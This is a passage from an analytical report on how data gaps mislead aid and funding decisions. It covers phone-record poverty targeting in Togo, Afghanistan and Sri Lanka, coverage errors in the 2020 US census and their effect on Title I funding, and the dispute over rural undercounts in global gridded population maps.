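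This is a good argument for the decision Togo faced, but it requires looking at every available option. The voter registry recorded occupations, so the government could have paid farm workers first. It did not consider this, but Aiken and colleagues describe it as feasible with the data available at the time. Compared with that rule, the phone model's advantage falls to 6 points in the rural programme, and the model does slightly worse in the national simulation.

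The advantage also depends on recent data. Among survey respondents whose phone records went back to 2019, exclusion error was 49 per cent with a current model, 54 per cent with a model trained on the 2018–19 survey, and 56 per cent when the phone records were old as well. Choosing the poorest prefectures gave 57 per cent. A government that kept using the same model for about two years would lose more than half of its advantage over choosing by prefecture, and nearly all of it if the phone records were equally old. The old and new surveys also differed in other ways, so age may not explain the whole loss.

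In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) put the cost of screening a household at 4.00 dollars with a proxy means test, 2.20 dollars with a ranking by the community, and close to nothing with phone records. Novissi's rural phase had about 26 dollars per registrant, so interviewing everyone at 4 dollars each would have used 15 per cent of the budget. A much more accurate list might have justified that expense, but time and the risk of infection were stronger reasons not to send interviewers.

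The more recent *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared targeting methods in Bangladesh, in a setting where all of them were possible. The researchers obtained records from all the major phone companies, surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households and had communities rank their members by wealth. The aim was to choose the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of 300 dollars. The proxy means test was the most accurate method, but phone records were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen.

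By a rough calculation, screening 106,000 households at 4 dollars each costs 424,000 dollars, about 6 per cent of the 6.6 million dollars in payments. If the payments were 30 dollars instead of 300, screening would cost 64 per cent as much as the payments. A version of the paper that adds data from Togo, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, estimates that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. By that estimate, most countries would do better with another method even if every phone company shared its records.

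### Data types, sample size and sampling in four countries

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis for four countries. The table gives the correlation between predicted and surveyed scores on an index of household assets.

| Country | People surveyed | Where they live | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | Whole country | 0.59 |
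| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | Whole country | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |

Malawi had the largest sample but a much lower correlation than Togo, partly, it seems, because its sample was entirely urban. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the whole country, but 0.33 to 0.51 for towns alone and 0.32 to 0.37 for the countryside alone. As with satellite maps, a good part of the national accuracy comes from telling towns from villages. Phone records can still be useful for a rural programme. When the researchers limited Togo's national simulation to rural areas, geographic rules lost more accuracy than the phone model did, so the phone model's lead grew.

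Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed for labels and then slowly, though it was still rising beyond 4,000. Call records alone did nearly as well as all the data combined, with correlations of up to 0.52, compared with up to 0.33 for mobile-money records and 0.14 for internet use. A government short of time could therefore ask phone companies for call and text records only.

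The choice of what to predict mattered at least as much. Assets and other long-term measures of poverty were the easiest to predict. Correlations for consumption ranged from 0.09 to 0.54, but those for food security never exceeded 0.17 and those for income were close to zero. This is a serious limit for emergency aid, which has to find people who are going hungry now. Aiken and colleagues could not test in Togo whether phone records can reveal a sudden loss of income.

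### Sri Lanka and places without labels

Novissi's model was trained on data from people in the same 100 cantons where it was later used to choose recipients. A country with patchier surveys would have to apply the model in places where it had no labels, and some of what Togo's model learned could not be used there. For example, if no surveyed person makes calls from a certain prefecture, the model can't learn what calls from there indicate about wealth.

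In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues withheld whole provinces from a model that used both phone and satellite data, then tested it on them. In the Northern Province, the model found only 46 per cent of the poorest quarter of divisions, compared with the 25 per cent that random choice would find. The results for Uva and North Central were also below 60 per cent.

The researchers would have seen little sign of this in the more usual test. When they set aside divisions at random, so that most had close neighbours in the training data, the model found 87 per cent of the poorest quarter. The figure fell to 83 per cent when they set aside whole districts. The studies in Togo and Afghanistan split people at random. That method suits a programme that has surveyed the population it serves, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would work in a new region.

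Sri Lanka's phone data was also coarser, because the researchers had averages for each cell tower rather than records for each person. They gave each division the values of the towers that covered it. Rural towers are far apart, so neighbouring villages often share the same values. Phone data alone did about as well as satellite data at finding the 25 poorest districts (67 versus 69 per cent), but worse at finding the 100 poorest divisions (34 versus 44 per cent).

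Averages of this kind could hide a poor village among richer ones, which may partly explain why errors were 11 per cent larger in the divisions that differ most from their neighbours. Across all divisions, though, this contrast was only weakly correlated with the size of the error (rank correlation 0.08). Algama and colleagues measured the contrast by comparing each division's census wealth with the mean of its eight nearest neighbours, so a ministry without a recent census could not use it to find where its map is likely to be wrong.

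### What the fairness audit covered

In Togo, Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone model treated some groups worse than others. They compared each person's predicted rank with their true rank, and looked for groups that the model consistently placed too high or too low. They also calculated, for each group,

share of the group selected − share of the group that is poor

A negative result means the group gets fewer places than its poverty rate would justify. The audit covered gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. It found small differences between groups but no sign that the phone model systematically excluded women or any ethnic group. The largest imbalances came from the geographic rules.

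The second measure can miss serious errors. Suppose 29 people in a group of 100 are poor and the programme selects 29, but only 9 of the people it selects are poor. The difference between the number selected and the number poor is zero, although the programme has left out 20 of the 29 poor people.

A larger limitation is that the audit covered only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171 in the face-to-face survey, whose phone number matched the companies' records, and compared only the heads of those households. Among rural adults, 71 per cent of men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of women. So the model may well have been fair to the women it scored, while the requirement to have a phone kept out far more women than men.

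### Where people dropped out

A poor person could miss out on Novissi at many points, most of which had nothing to do with the model.

| Point of loss | Evidence from Togo |
|---|---|
| No phone | Half of rural adults owned one in 2018–19, though ownership has probably grown since |
| Shared phone | Common; several people could register on one phone, but each needed a SIM card |
| Phone on another network | Not a problem in Togo, where both companies shared records |
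| Little or no recent use | 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no outgoing call or text in the previous months |
| No answer to the survey | 65% of the numbers called did not lead to an interview |
| No voter card | 2 to 17% of adults |
| No attempt to register | 54 to 65% of eligible people |
| Failed registration | 28% of those who tried |
| Phone score too high | 53% of the poorest 29% of those surveyed |

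When someone does not answer the survey, the training data loses a label, and the model may work less well for similar people. Unlike the other problems, nonresponse does not directly cause anyone to lose a payment. When people share a SIM card, one set of records mixes the habits of several people.

These losses overlap, so multiplying the percentages would be misleading. Aiken and colleagues used the phone survey to follow the same people through each step. Of every 100 people among the poorest 29 per cent, about 39 never tried to register, 13 tried and failed, and 19 registered but had a phone score too high to qualify. The other 29 qualified. A perfect model would have raised this to 47 at most, so better publicity and easier registration could have helped more people than a better model.

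Everyone in that survey had a working phone. If only half of the poorest rural adults had one, and the other steps were unchanged, about 14 in 100 would have qualified. The true figure is unknown because the survey could not reach people without phones.

### Afghan households without phone records

Aiken and colleagues' study in Afghanistan does include such people. It uses a household survey from 80 of the poorest villages in Balkh province, where a government programme gave livestock, cash and training to "ultra-poor" households. Households qualified if their community ranked them as extremely poor and they met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. About 6 per cent of households qualified.

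Of the 2,814 households in the analysis, only 535 had a phone number that matched the records of the one company that shared them. Another 1,807 had a phone that was on a different network or had not been active, and 472 had no phone. The survey deliberately included many ultra-poor households, which were the most likely to need help but were less likely than others to have matching records. They made up 27 per cent of the matched group, 40 per cent of the other phone owners and 66 per cent of those without a phone.

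The study measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as needier than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. Guessing scores 0.5. Among the 535 matched households, phone records scored 0.68, household assets 0.73, consumption 0.71, and all three combined 0.78.

The researchers then added the households without phones and weighted the data to match the villages, where 84 per cent of households had a phone. The programme could rank the households without phones either first or last for aid.

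| Method | AUC | Share of ultra-poor households reached |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.72 | 10% |
| Consumption | 0.70 | 15% |
| Phone records, households without phones first | 0.68 | 11% |
| Phone records, households without phones last | 0.51 | 12% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 5% |

The drop from 0.68 to 0.51 has a simple explanation. Let s be the share of ultra-poor households without a phone and t the share of other households without one. Take one household of each type. The place of phoneless households in the queue affects which of the two ranks as needier only if exactly one has no phone. Putting such households first gives the right answer when it is the ultra-poor one, which has probability s(1 − t). Putting them last gives the right answer when it is the other one, which has probability t(1 − s). The difference in AUC is therefore

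s(1 − t) − t(1 − s) = s − t

In the survey, 28 per cent of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The predicted difference is 0.16, close to the 0.17 in the table. Treating the lack of a phone as a sign of need thus helps only to the extent that poor people are less likely to have one. It would help less as phones spread, and people might hide their phones if they knew about the rule.

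The last column of the table is less encouraging than the AUC. The simulated programme had places for about 5.5 per cent of households, while 16 per cent had no phone. If households without phones come first, they fill every place. The programme then chooses among them at random and reaches 11 per cent of the ultra-poor, with no contribution from the phone model. If they come last, the programme reaches 12 per cent of the ultra-poor, but none of those without a phone. AUC averages over programmes of every size, so it can obscure poor results in a small one.

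When the researchers also included phone owners without matching records, AUC was 0.52 if unmatched households were ranked first and 0.48 if they were ranked last. For the villages as a whole, records from a single company were therefore no better than guessing.

### Whether reweighting can recover people without phones

Weighting gives more influence to the kinds of people a survey reached too rarely. In Togo, 58 per cent of respondents with a voter card had tried to register for Novissi, but weighting lowered the figure to 45 per cent. The weights corrected for which subscribers the researchers chose to call and which of them answered. They could make the sample represent phone users, but not people without phones, because the sample contained none.

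An analyst could go further and give extra weight to phone owners who resemble people without phones. This can correct an average if the two groups are equally well off once they match on everything observed, which is the missing-at-random assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has equal numbers of urban and rural households:

| | Share with a phone | Daily consumption, with phone | Daily consumption, without phone |
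|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 90% | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| Rural | 50% | $2.00 | $1.50 |

True average consumption is 2.58 dollars. The average among phone owners is 2.96 dollars, and weighting them to match the urban and rural populations lowers it to 2.75 dollars. That removes a little over half of the error. The rest remains because people without phones are poorer in both urban and rural areas.

Real data suggest that this problem is common. In Togo, households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for the others, though some of the others may have had a phone and declined to share the number. Part of that gap reflects where people live. But in Afghanistan, households without phones were much poorer in assets even though all the households surveyed were in poor villages in the same province, so weighting by location alone would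 probably not correct for the difference there. Weighting by better variables might correct for more of it, but checking this requires a survey that includes people without phones.

Even with perfect weights, an aid programme would not know whom to pay, because weighting changes the model f, but a person without phone records has no x to put into it. The programme could give them the average score of their neighbours, but Algama and colleagues point out that adding up the neighbours' records does not make up for the missing ones. To distinguish between people without phones, somebody has to collect information about them in another way. Aiken and colleagues recommend alternative ways to register and receive payments, including manual enrolment, and a way to appeal.

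## The 2020 United States census

Censuses also miss people, although they should include those who have no phone and therefore no call records to score. The United States has taken a census every ten years since 1790, and the errors in its counts are unusually well documented because the Census Bureau now checks each one against independent evidence.

### How a missed person changes estimated need

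*Citizenship question effects on household survey response* says that census counts are used in population estimates, survey weights and the denominators of statistics. Census errors can reach a learned system through any of these.

Suppose a town has 1,000 renters, of whom 300 are poor, and 1,000 homeowners, of whom 100 are poor. The census counts every homeowner but only 900 of the renters. A survey then correctly measures poverty rates of 30 per cent among renters and 10 per cent among homeowners, and analysts weight its answers to match the census. They estimate 270 poor renters and 100 poor homeowners, a total of 370 poor people instead of 400. A model trained to predict this number learns from a label that is too low. More interviews would not fix the error, because the weights would still add up to the wrong total.

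An undercount can make need look higher when the census count is the denominator of a rate. If a town of 2,000 people registers 19 deaths, its death rate is 9.5 per 1,000, but dividing by a census count of 1,900 gives 10. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* warns that census counts tend to under-represent non-white people, which causes problems for studies of health inequality.

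These errors can last a decade. The Bureau's yearly population estimates start from the latest census, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Sets Dec. 8 Webinar on Vintage 2026 Population Estimates Methodology* (2026). The National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026) reports that census data help determine how 353 federal programmes distribute $2.8 trillion a year.

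### Who the census missed and who it counted twice

After each census, the Bureau runs a Post-Enumeration Survey. Interviewers visit a separate sample of households, and staff match the people they find to census records. The survey leaves out nursing homes, student dormitories and remote parts of Alaska. The Bureau uses it to estimate the true population and reports coverage error as

(census count − estimated population) / estimated population

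A negative figure is an undercount. The 2020 results come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022).

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | +0.01% | −0.24% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
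| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| Children under five | −0.72% | −2.79% |

The national error for 2020 is about one standard error from zero, so it is not statistically significant. The changes since 2010 for Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and Asian residents were larger than sampling error would explain. Sampling error could explain the changes for Black residents and for people on reservations, although the undercounts of both groups were statistically significant in both years.

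The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) treats these differences between groups as more worrying than any national error, because many uses of the census divide a fixed total. The gap between the Hispanic and non-Hispanic White figures grew from 2.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

Net figures also hide many errors that cancel out. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly. Roughly 7 million duplicates and other mistaken records, and 11 million records that the Bureau filled in statistically, offset nearly all of these omissions in the total. Errors that cancel out in the total can still mislead a model about where poor people live, for example when a homeowner is counted twice and a renter is missed. The omission rate was 3.5 per cent for non-Hispanic White residents, 10.2 per cent for Black residents and 10.5 per cent for Hispanic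 residents. It was higher in neighbourhoods where fewer households had answered the census without a visit.

The survey found that the census undercounted renters by 1.48 per cent and overcounted homeowners by 0.43 per cent. The Bureau breaks coverage down by age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and tenure but not by income, so researchers have to infer from these groups how many poor people the census missed.

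### Estimating the people whom both counts missed

The survey misses people as well, so the Bureau cannot simply add those it finds to the census. It uses dual-system estimation, which infers the number missing from both counts. Take an area where the census finds 900 people, the survey finds 500, and 450 appear in both:

| | Found by the survey | Missed by the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the census | 450 | 450 | 900 |
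| Missed by the census | 50 | ? | ? |
| Total | 500 | ? | ? |

The survey found 450 of the 900 people in the census, or half. If it also found half of everyone else, its 500 people are half of the true population N:

450 / 900 = 500 / N

N = 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000

The missing cell is therefore 50, and the census has a coverage error of −10 per cent. In practice the Bureau first corrects for duplicates, mistaken records and records with too little information to match.

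The calculation assumes independence, meaning that people in the census are neither more nor less likely than others to be in the survey. To support this assumption, the Bureau keeps the two operations apart and has survey staff draw up their own address lists. But both operations may still miss the same people. If another 100 people in the area avoid all officials, the three known counts stay at 900, 500 and 450. The estimate is still 1,000 when the true population is 1,100, so an undercount of 18 per cent looks like one of 10 per cent.

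The bias can arise even when everyone can be reached. In the next example, both operations find one half of the population harder to reach than the other, but the two counts are independent within each half.

| | True population | Census | Survey | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 | 500 |
| Hard to reach | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 | 500 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 750 | 600 | 480 | 938 |

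Each half's own estimate is correct, but the combined one is too low. If p is a person's chance of being in the census and q the chance of being in the survey, the combined estimate is roughly

N × (average p × average q) / (average p × average q + covariance of p and q)

The covariance is positive when people who are hard for the census to find are also hard for the survey to find. Here it is 0.03, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.45 / 0.48, or about 938.

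If people are hard to reach because they rent, the Bureau can estimate renters and owners separately and add the results, since both questionnaires record whether people rent or own. It does this for several characteristics, and more recently with a regression. This works if the data still missing are missing at random, given what the forms record. If people are hard to reach for a reason neither form records, such as fear of officials, the Bureau cannot separate them from everyone else. And if fearful people are also poorer than others with the same recorded characteristics, the data on their poverty are missing not at random. As with the aid office's records, more data of the same kind would not correct this.

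Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If staff miss 10 of the 450 matches, perhaps because of misspelled names, the estimate rises to 900 × 500 / 440, or about 1,023. Matching was harder than usual in 2020. The pandemic delayed interviews, which ran in two rounds from September 2020 to March 2021, so some people had to recall where they had lived almost a year before. The share of households without a usable interview rose from 3.6 per cent in 2010 to 16.8 per cent in 2020. Standard errors were generally 60 to 80 per cent larger than in 2010, and they reflect only sampling error, not matching mistakes or dependence between the two counts.

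The National Academies suggest that growing distrust of government contributed to the low response. The same distrust presumably also kept some people out of the census. If so, the survey underestimated omissions among distrustful people.

### Checking the census against birth and death records

Demographic analysis estimates the population without interviewing a sample of households about the census. For most ages it adds up existing records:

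population = births − deaths + net immigration

For people aged 75 and over, the 2020 version used enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

According to *Coming To Our Census*, Philip Hauser, later acting director of the 1950 census, once had to convince the Bureau's director that the census missed people. He reportedly showed that it had counted more people aged 10 to 19 in 1930 than children aged 0 to 9 in 1920. There was little immigration after 1924, so the earlier census had probably missed many children.

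Birth certificates exist whether or not families respond to the census or the survey, so this method can include children whom both missed. By this method, the 2020 undercount of children under five was 5.4 per cent, about twice the survey's estimate. The Bureau attributes the gap to differences in method, and children missing from both counts would produce a gap in this direction. The survey's estimate for young children almost quadrupled from 2010 to 2020, while the estimate from records rose only from 4.6 to 5.4 per cent.

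Demographic analysis can't separate renters from owners, and it can't produce general state estimates because records of moves between states are too poor. Its national result for 2020 ranges from a 0.22 per cent overcount to a 1.21 per cent undercount, depending on assumptions about migration, births and Medicare enrolment. For Hispanic children under five, the range is from a slight overcount to a 14 per cent undercount. Much of that spread comes from whether the analyst classes a baby as Hispanic by the mother's ethnicity alone or by either parent's. The method is therefore least certain for one of the groups with the largest undercounts in the survey.

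### From counting errors to school funding

Title I, a programme that began in 1965, gives federal money to school districts with many poor children. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) summarises its main formula as

district's entitlement = eligible children × adjusted state spending per pupil

Congress limits the total, so a district's grant depends on its share of all entitlements. Most eligible children are poor and aged 5 to 17, and their number comes from the Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates. This programme fits regressions to survey answers, tax and food-assistance records, and population estimates, so it is a learned allocation system that has been in use for decades.

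If districts receive the same amount per child, a district whose count is off by a fraction c, when the average error is c̄, has its grant multiplied by

(1 + c) / (1 + c̄)

If every district were undercounted at the same rate, their grants would not change. Measured against the national average coverage error of −0.24 per cent, a district with the average error for Hispanic residents would lose about 4.8 per cent of its grant, and one with the average error for non-Hispanic White residents would gain 1.9 per cent. These estimates are rough because they assume that the errors carry through the poverty model unchanged. Tax and food-assistance records could reduce the errors, and a larger undercount among the poor would increase them.

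Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, studied how other errors in the poverty estimates affect Title I. They treated each district's official estimate as the truth, added random error of the size suggested by the Bureau's guidance, and reran the funding formula. Over 1,000 repetitions, districts lost a combined average of $1.06 billion in entitlements.

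They then added noise of the kind that agencies use to protect privacy. In this method, called differential privacy, an agency randomly alters published figures so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. The noise increased the loss by only about 50 million dollars, or 5 per cent. The Commerce Department has since restricted the Census Bureau's use of such noise, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), but on these figures the restriction would do little to make school funding more accurate.

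The size of the loss is less certain than this comparison. In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) object that the official estimates already contain errors, so adding more noise to them does not reproduce the likely range of true values. They instead simulated true poverty counts with two methods that shrink the estimates towards a common value. One gave nearly the same loss, 1.06 billion dollars, but the other gave 2.39 billion. Privacy noise added less than 5 per cent to the loss under both methods.

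All the simulations assume that the official estimates are right on average, so these figures exclude any systematic undercount and cannot show whether census omissions cost poor districts more or less than random error does. Random error can still affect some districts more than others. A district needs at least 10 eligible children for a basic grant, so one with 12 that is equally likely to be estimated at 8 or 16 will get nothing half the time and be paid for 8 children on average. Steed and colleagues found that existing data error particularly disadvantages marginalised groups, and that changes to funding policy can reduce the disparity.

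A model's errors can also be much larger than the census's. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) simulated a Bureau statistician who has income labels only from California. The model overestimated average income by 8 per cent in Massachusetts, 23 per cent in Oregon and 29 per cent in Alabama. The real programme has survey data from every state, so these figures show the error that missing labels can cause, not the error in actual Title I grants.

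### Why the official count stays uncorrected

The Post-Enumeration Survey does not change the census count, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) explains. Part of the reason is legal. After the 1990 census, New York and other places sued because the Commerce Secretary had refused to adjust the count. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996), citing Congress's "virtually unlimited discretion" over the census. In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), the Court ruled that the Census Act forbids using statistical sampling to apportion House seats among the states.

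The 1999 ruling does not bar funding formulas from using adjusted figures, and the main objections to that use are statistical. The survey is too small to measure coverage directly in most places, so to correct the count for a city or county, the Bureau would have to apply coverage rates estimated for larger groups. *Alternative formulas for synthetic dual system estimation in the 2000 census* (2008) describes the groups used for the 2000 census, which were defined by combinations of race, tenure, type of area, region and local mail response rate.

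Correcting every local count for the 2020 national undercount of Black residents, 3.3 per cent, would mean multiplying each by 1 / 0.967, or 1.034. In a city where the census had counted every Black resident, the adjusted figure would be 3.4 per cent too high, while in one where it had missed a tenth of them, the figure would still be 7 per cent too low. The adjustment could therefore make each group's national share more accurate but some cities' figures less accurate.

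State results raise similar doubts. The survey found significant undercounts in six states, including Texas and Florida, and significant overcounts in eight, including New York. Yet it found no significant error in California, where the Hispanic share of the population is as large as in Texas. The National Academies note this apparent inconsistency and that the state figures come from a national regression. They also urge caution about a simulation that used the state results to reassign House seats, in which Florida gained three seats instead of one and Texas gained three instead of two.

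The survey can also be wrong about the nation. After the 2000 census, its first results showed a net undercount while demographic analysis showed a slight overcount. Further checks revealed that the survey had accepted many duplicate census records as correct, and the Bureau lowered its estimate of the undercount. (The National Academies' account gives the year as 2010, but cites a 2004 review of the 2000 census.)

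These are good reasons not to adjust every neighbourhood by a national rate, but weaker reasons for using uncorrected figures to divide money between large populations. Doing so assumes that the coverage error is zero for each group, which the survey contradicts. The National Academies recommend that the Bureau try models that estimate coverage for smaller areas and groups, much as its poverty programme does for income.

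The Bureau already makes one limited correction. According to *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today*, it uses demographic analysis to adjust the starting point of its yearly population estimates. This changes the national mix of ages and sexes, which should restore some of the missing young children, but the population totals still come from the census. A county whose census total was too low therefore keeps most of that error.

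### Plans for 2030

The National Academies advise the Census Bureau to restore the Post-Enumeration Survey to at least its 2010 sample size and to test how much its results depend on matching and other assumptions. They also recommend comparing 2020 census records with other surveys and government records to learn which people the census misses.

In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would make three main changes, according to the Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The Bureau would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to apportion House seats. It would define a person's usual residence as the place where they lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, backed up by records such as tax forms. It would also drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

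The Bureau argues in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the census has a single constitutional purpose, to apportion House seats, and that it should not ask about race. Critics are more concerned with the census's other uses, and the National Education Policy Center's *Proposed Census Updates Could Shortchange Kids* (2026) warns that the proposed changes could cause undercounts that reduce school funding. The effect on funding depends largely on whether the excluded noncitizens would still appear in the figures that guide spending. The Census Project describes an exclusion from the apportionment count, but the National Association of Counties reads the rule as limiting census data collection to citizens and permanent residents.

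Dropping the race and ethnicity questions would make unequal coverage harder to detect and would not reduce the number of people the census misses. Without a census count of Hispanic residents, the Bureau could not calculate their coverage error as it did in 2020 unless it took ethnicity from other records.

The public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the 2 November 2026 deadline, most of them opposed. The Bureau has tested new field methods in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, including using mail carriers as census-takers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) reports that the Postal Service refused to let inspectors watch some of that work directly.

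## The dispute over rural people in global population maps

Governments often publish census results only for large areas, but a clinic or a food delivery has to go to a particular place. Gridded population maps fill this gap by dividing a country into squares, usually 100 metres or a kilometre across, and estimating how many people live in each. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested five global maps and concluded that even the best of them shows fewer than half the people in rural areas. Their critics reply that most of the people counted as missing are on the maps, but in the wrong squares.

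### How census totals become squares

The five maps all start from census totals and divide them up. The simplest, Gridded Population of the World (GWP), spreads each census unit's people evenly over its area. GHS-POP, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, spreads them in proportion to the volume of buildings in each square:

people in square = people in census unit × building volume in square / building volume in unit

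WorldPop, from the University of Southampton, divides the total using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs include night-time light. When satellites miss a house, all of these methods keep the total the same but assign the house's residents to other squares.

Governments without good local data use such maps to decide where to build a road or hospital and how much medicine to send. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) also lists vaccination campaigns and disaster response as uses. Planners draw survey samples from the maps too, according to *Advances in small area population estimation* (Tatem, Boo and colleagues, 2026). A village that looks empty on the map may therefore miss out on both vaccines and the surveys that would have recorded its poverty.

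### The test at 307 dam sites

Láng-Ritter and colleagues needed headcounts that did not come from a census, so they used the number of people dam projects had moved to make way for reservoirs. National dam authorities report these figures to an international register, usually after surveys on the ground. Only about 4 per cent of the register's 62,000 dams had a figure. After the researchers excluded cities, small reservoirs and dams completed before 1980, 307 sites in 35 countries remained.

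They laid each reservoir's outline over a population map from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. The outlines were on average 18.8 per cent smaller than the reported reservoirs, so they multiplied the result by 1 / (1 − 0.188), or 1.23. They then summed over all sites and calculated

bias = (people on the map − people resettled) / people resettled

The maps cover different years, so the number of sites differs too. The site counts below come from the list in the supplement.

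| Map | Sites tested | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | 63 | −53% |
| GWP | 63 | −65% |
| GRUMP | 112 | −67% |
| LandScan | 63 | −68% |
| GHS-POP | 307 | −84% |

For the year 2000, all five maps covered the same 33 sites, and GHS-POP had the lowest count at every one.

The Na Hang reservoir in Vietnam displaced 4,000 people. The percentages that Láng-Ritter and colleagues list for their only site in Vietnam imply estimates of about 240 people in GHS-POP, 3,200 in GWP, 3,300 in GRUMP, 6,800 in WorldPop and 7,200 in LandScan. GHS-POP takes its census counts from GWP, according to *The three-dimensional structure of population density in world cities* (2025), so the gap between their estimates must come almost entirely from how the two maps distribute people.

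### Objections to the size of the bias

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) argue in *Billions uncounted?* that some resettled people had left before the date of the map. Germany's Brombachsee reservoir took almost 30 years from inception to completion, and the settlements were bought up early on. The resettlement figure would include their residents, but an accurate map from a few years before completion would not. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their test with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion. The results were similar, except that LandScan's bias shrank to −42 per cent because one large site dropped out. The earlier maps allow for ordinary delays, but not for a project as slow as Brombachsee.

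Koebe and colleagues also object to percentage errors for tiny populations. About 13 people lived at the site of another German reservoir, so a map showing 7 would be off by only 6 people but by 46 per cent. This is a good reason to ignore the study's figure for Germany, where the dams displaced roughly 100 people. It hardly affects the main results, which add up people across sites before calculating a percentage. But a few large sites dominate those results. Half the sites had fewer than 1,900 people, while one had 900,000, about a quarter of everyone in the study.

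The factor of 1.23 shows that the outlines do not match the areas people left, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the factor raises the maps' counts, so it cannot have created the shortfall. Without it, WorldPop's bias would be −62 per cent.

China is a bigger problem because it has 203 of the 307 sites. When Láng-Ritter and colleagues left it out, GRUMP's bias shrank from −67 to −12 per cent and WorldPop's grew from −53 to −71 per cent. WorldPop had been very accurate at the largest Chinese reservoir, while GRUMP's estimates had been far too low at a few large ones. Only 24 of WorldPop's sites are outside China. All five maps still underestimated the population, but the size of the bias and the ranking of the maps depend on a few sites. The study's advice to prefer WorldPop for large-scale work therefore has weak support.

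Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) raise the most damaging objection in *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They point out that the maps treat lakes and reservoirs as if they had never changed. A map for 2000 may therefore place a valley's residents on the shore of a reservoir that did not fill until 2008. The maps' building data also leave out houses that have since been demolished or flooded. If so, the dam sites should be among the places where the maps are least accurate. The team includes makers of several of the maps, who know these limits well but have a stake in the outcome.

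It is unclear how much of the shortfall this explains. WorldPop and LandScan showed more people at the Na Hang reservoir than the dam displaced, so the water data cannot have blanked out the whole reservoir. Repeating the test with water outlines from before each dam would help show how much of the shortfall is due to water. If most of it is, the dam sites reveal little about how accurate the maps are in ordinary villages.

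Uhl and colleagues add that the displaced people make up less than 0.05 per cent of the world's population. A random sample of that size would be more than enough, but these sites were not chosen at random. In the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer had already warned that the study overreached by generalising to all rural areas. Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledged in response that the sites are not statistically representative, but kept the general claim in their title.

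### Missing people and misplaced people

Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 6,000 in a town and 4,000 in a village, with the same volume of housing per person in both. The census publishes only the district total, and software distributes that total across a map in proportion to building volume. A ministry gives the district 10 dollars per person and opens a clinic in any settlement where the map shows at least 3,000 people.

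If the census misses 1,500 villagers, the software distributes 8,500 people, 60 per cent of them to the town. If the census counts everyone but satellites miss half the village's buildings, the village has a quarter of the detected building volume, so the software assigns it a quarter of the people.

| | Truth | Census misses 1,500 villagers | Satellites miss half the village's buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
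| Town | 6,000 | 5,100 | 7,500 |
| Village | 4,000 | 3,400 | 2,500 |
| District total | 10,000 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| District grant | $100,000 | $85,000 | $100,000 |
| Clinic in the village | Yes | Yes | No |

If the census misses people in the village, the district loses 15 per cent of its grant, and the town shares the loss even though everyone there was counted. If the census counts the villagers but the map puts them in the wrong place, the district still gets the correct grant, but the village loses its clinic.

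The two errors multiply:

people on map / true people = (census total / true total) × (village's share on map / village's true share)

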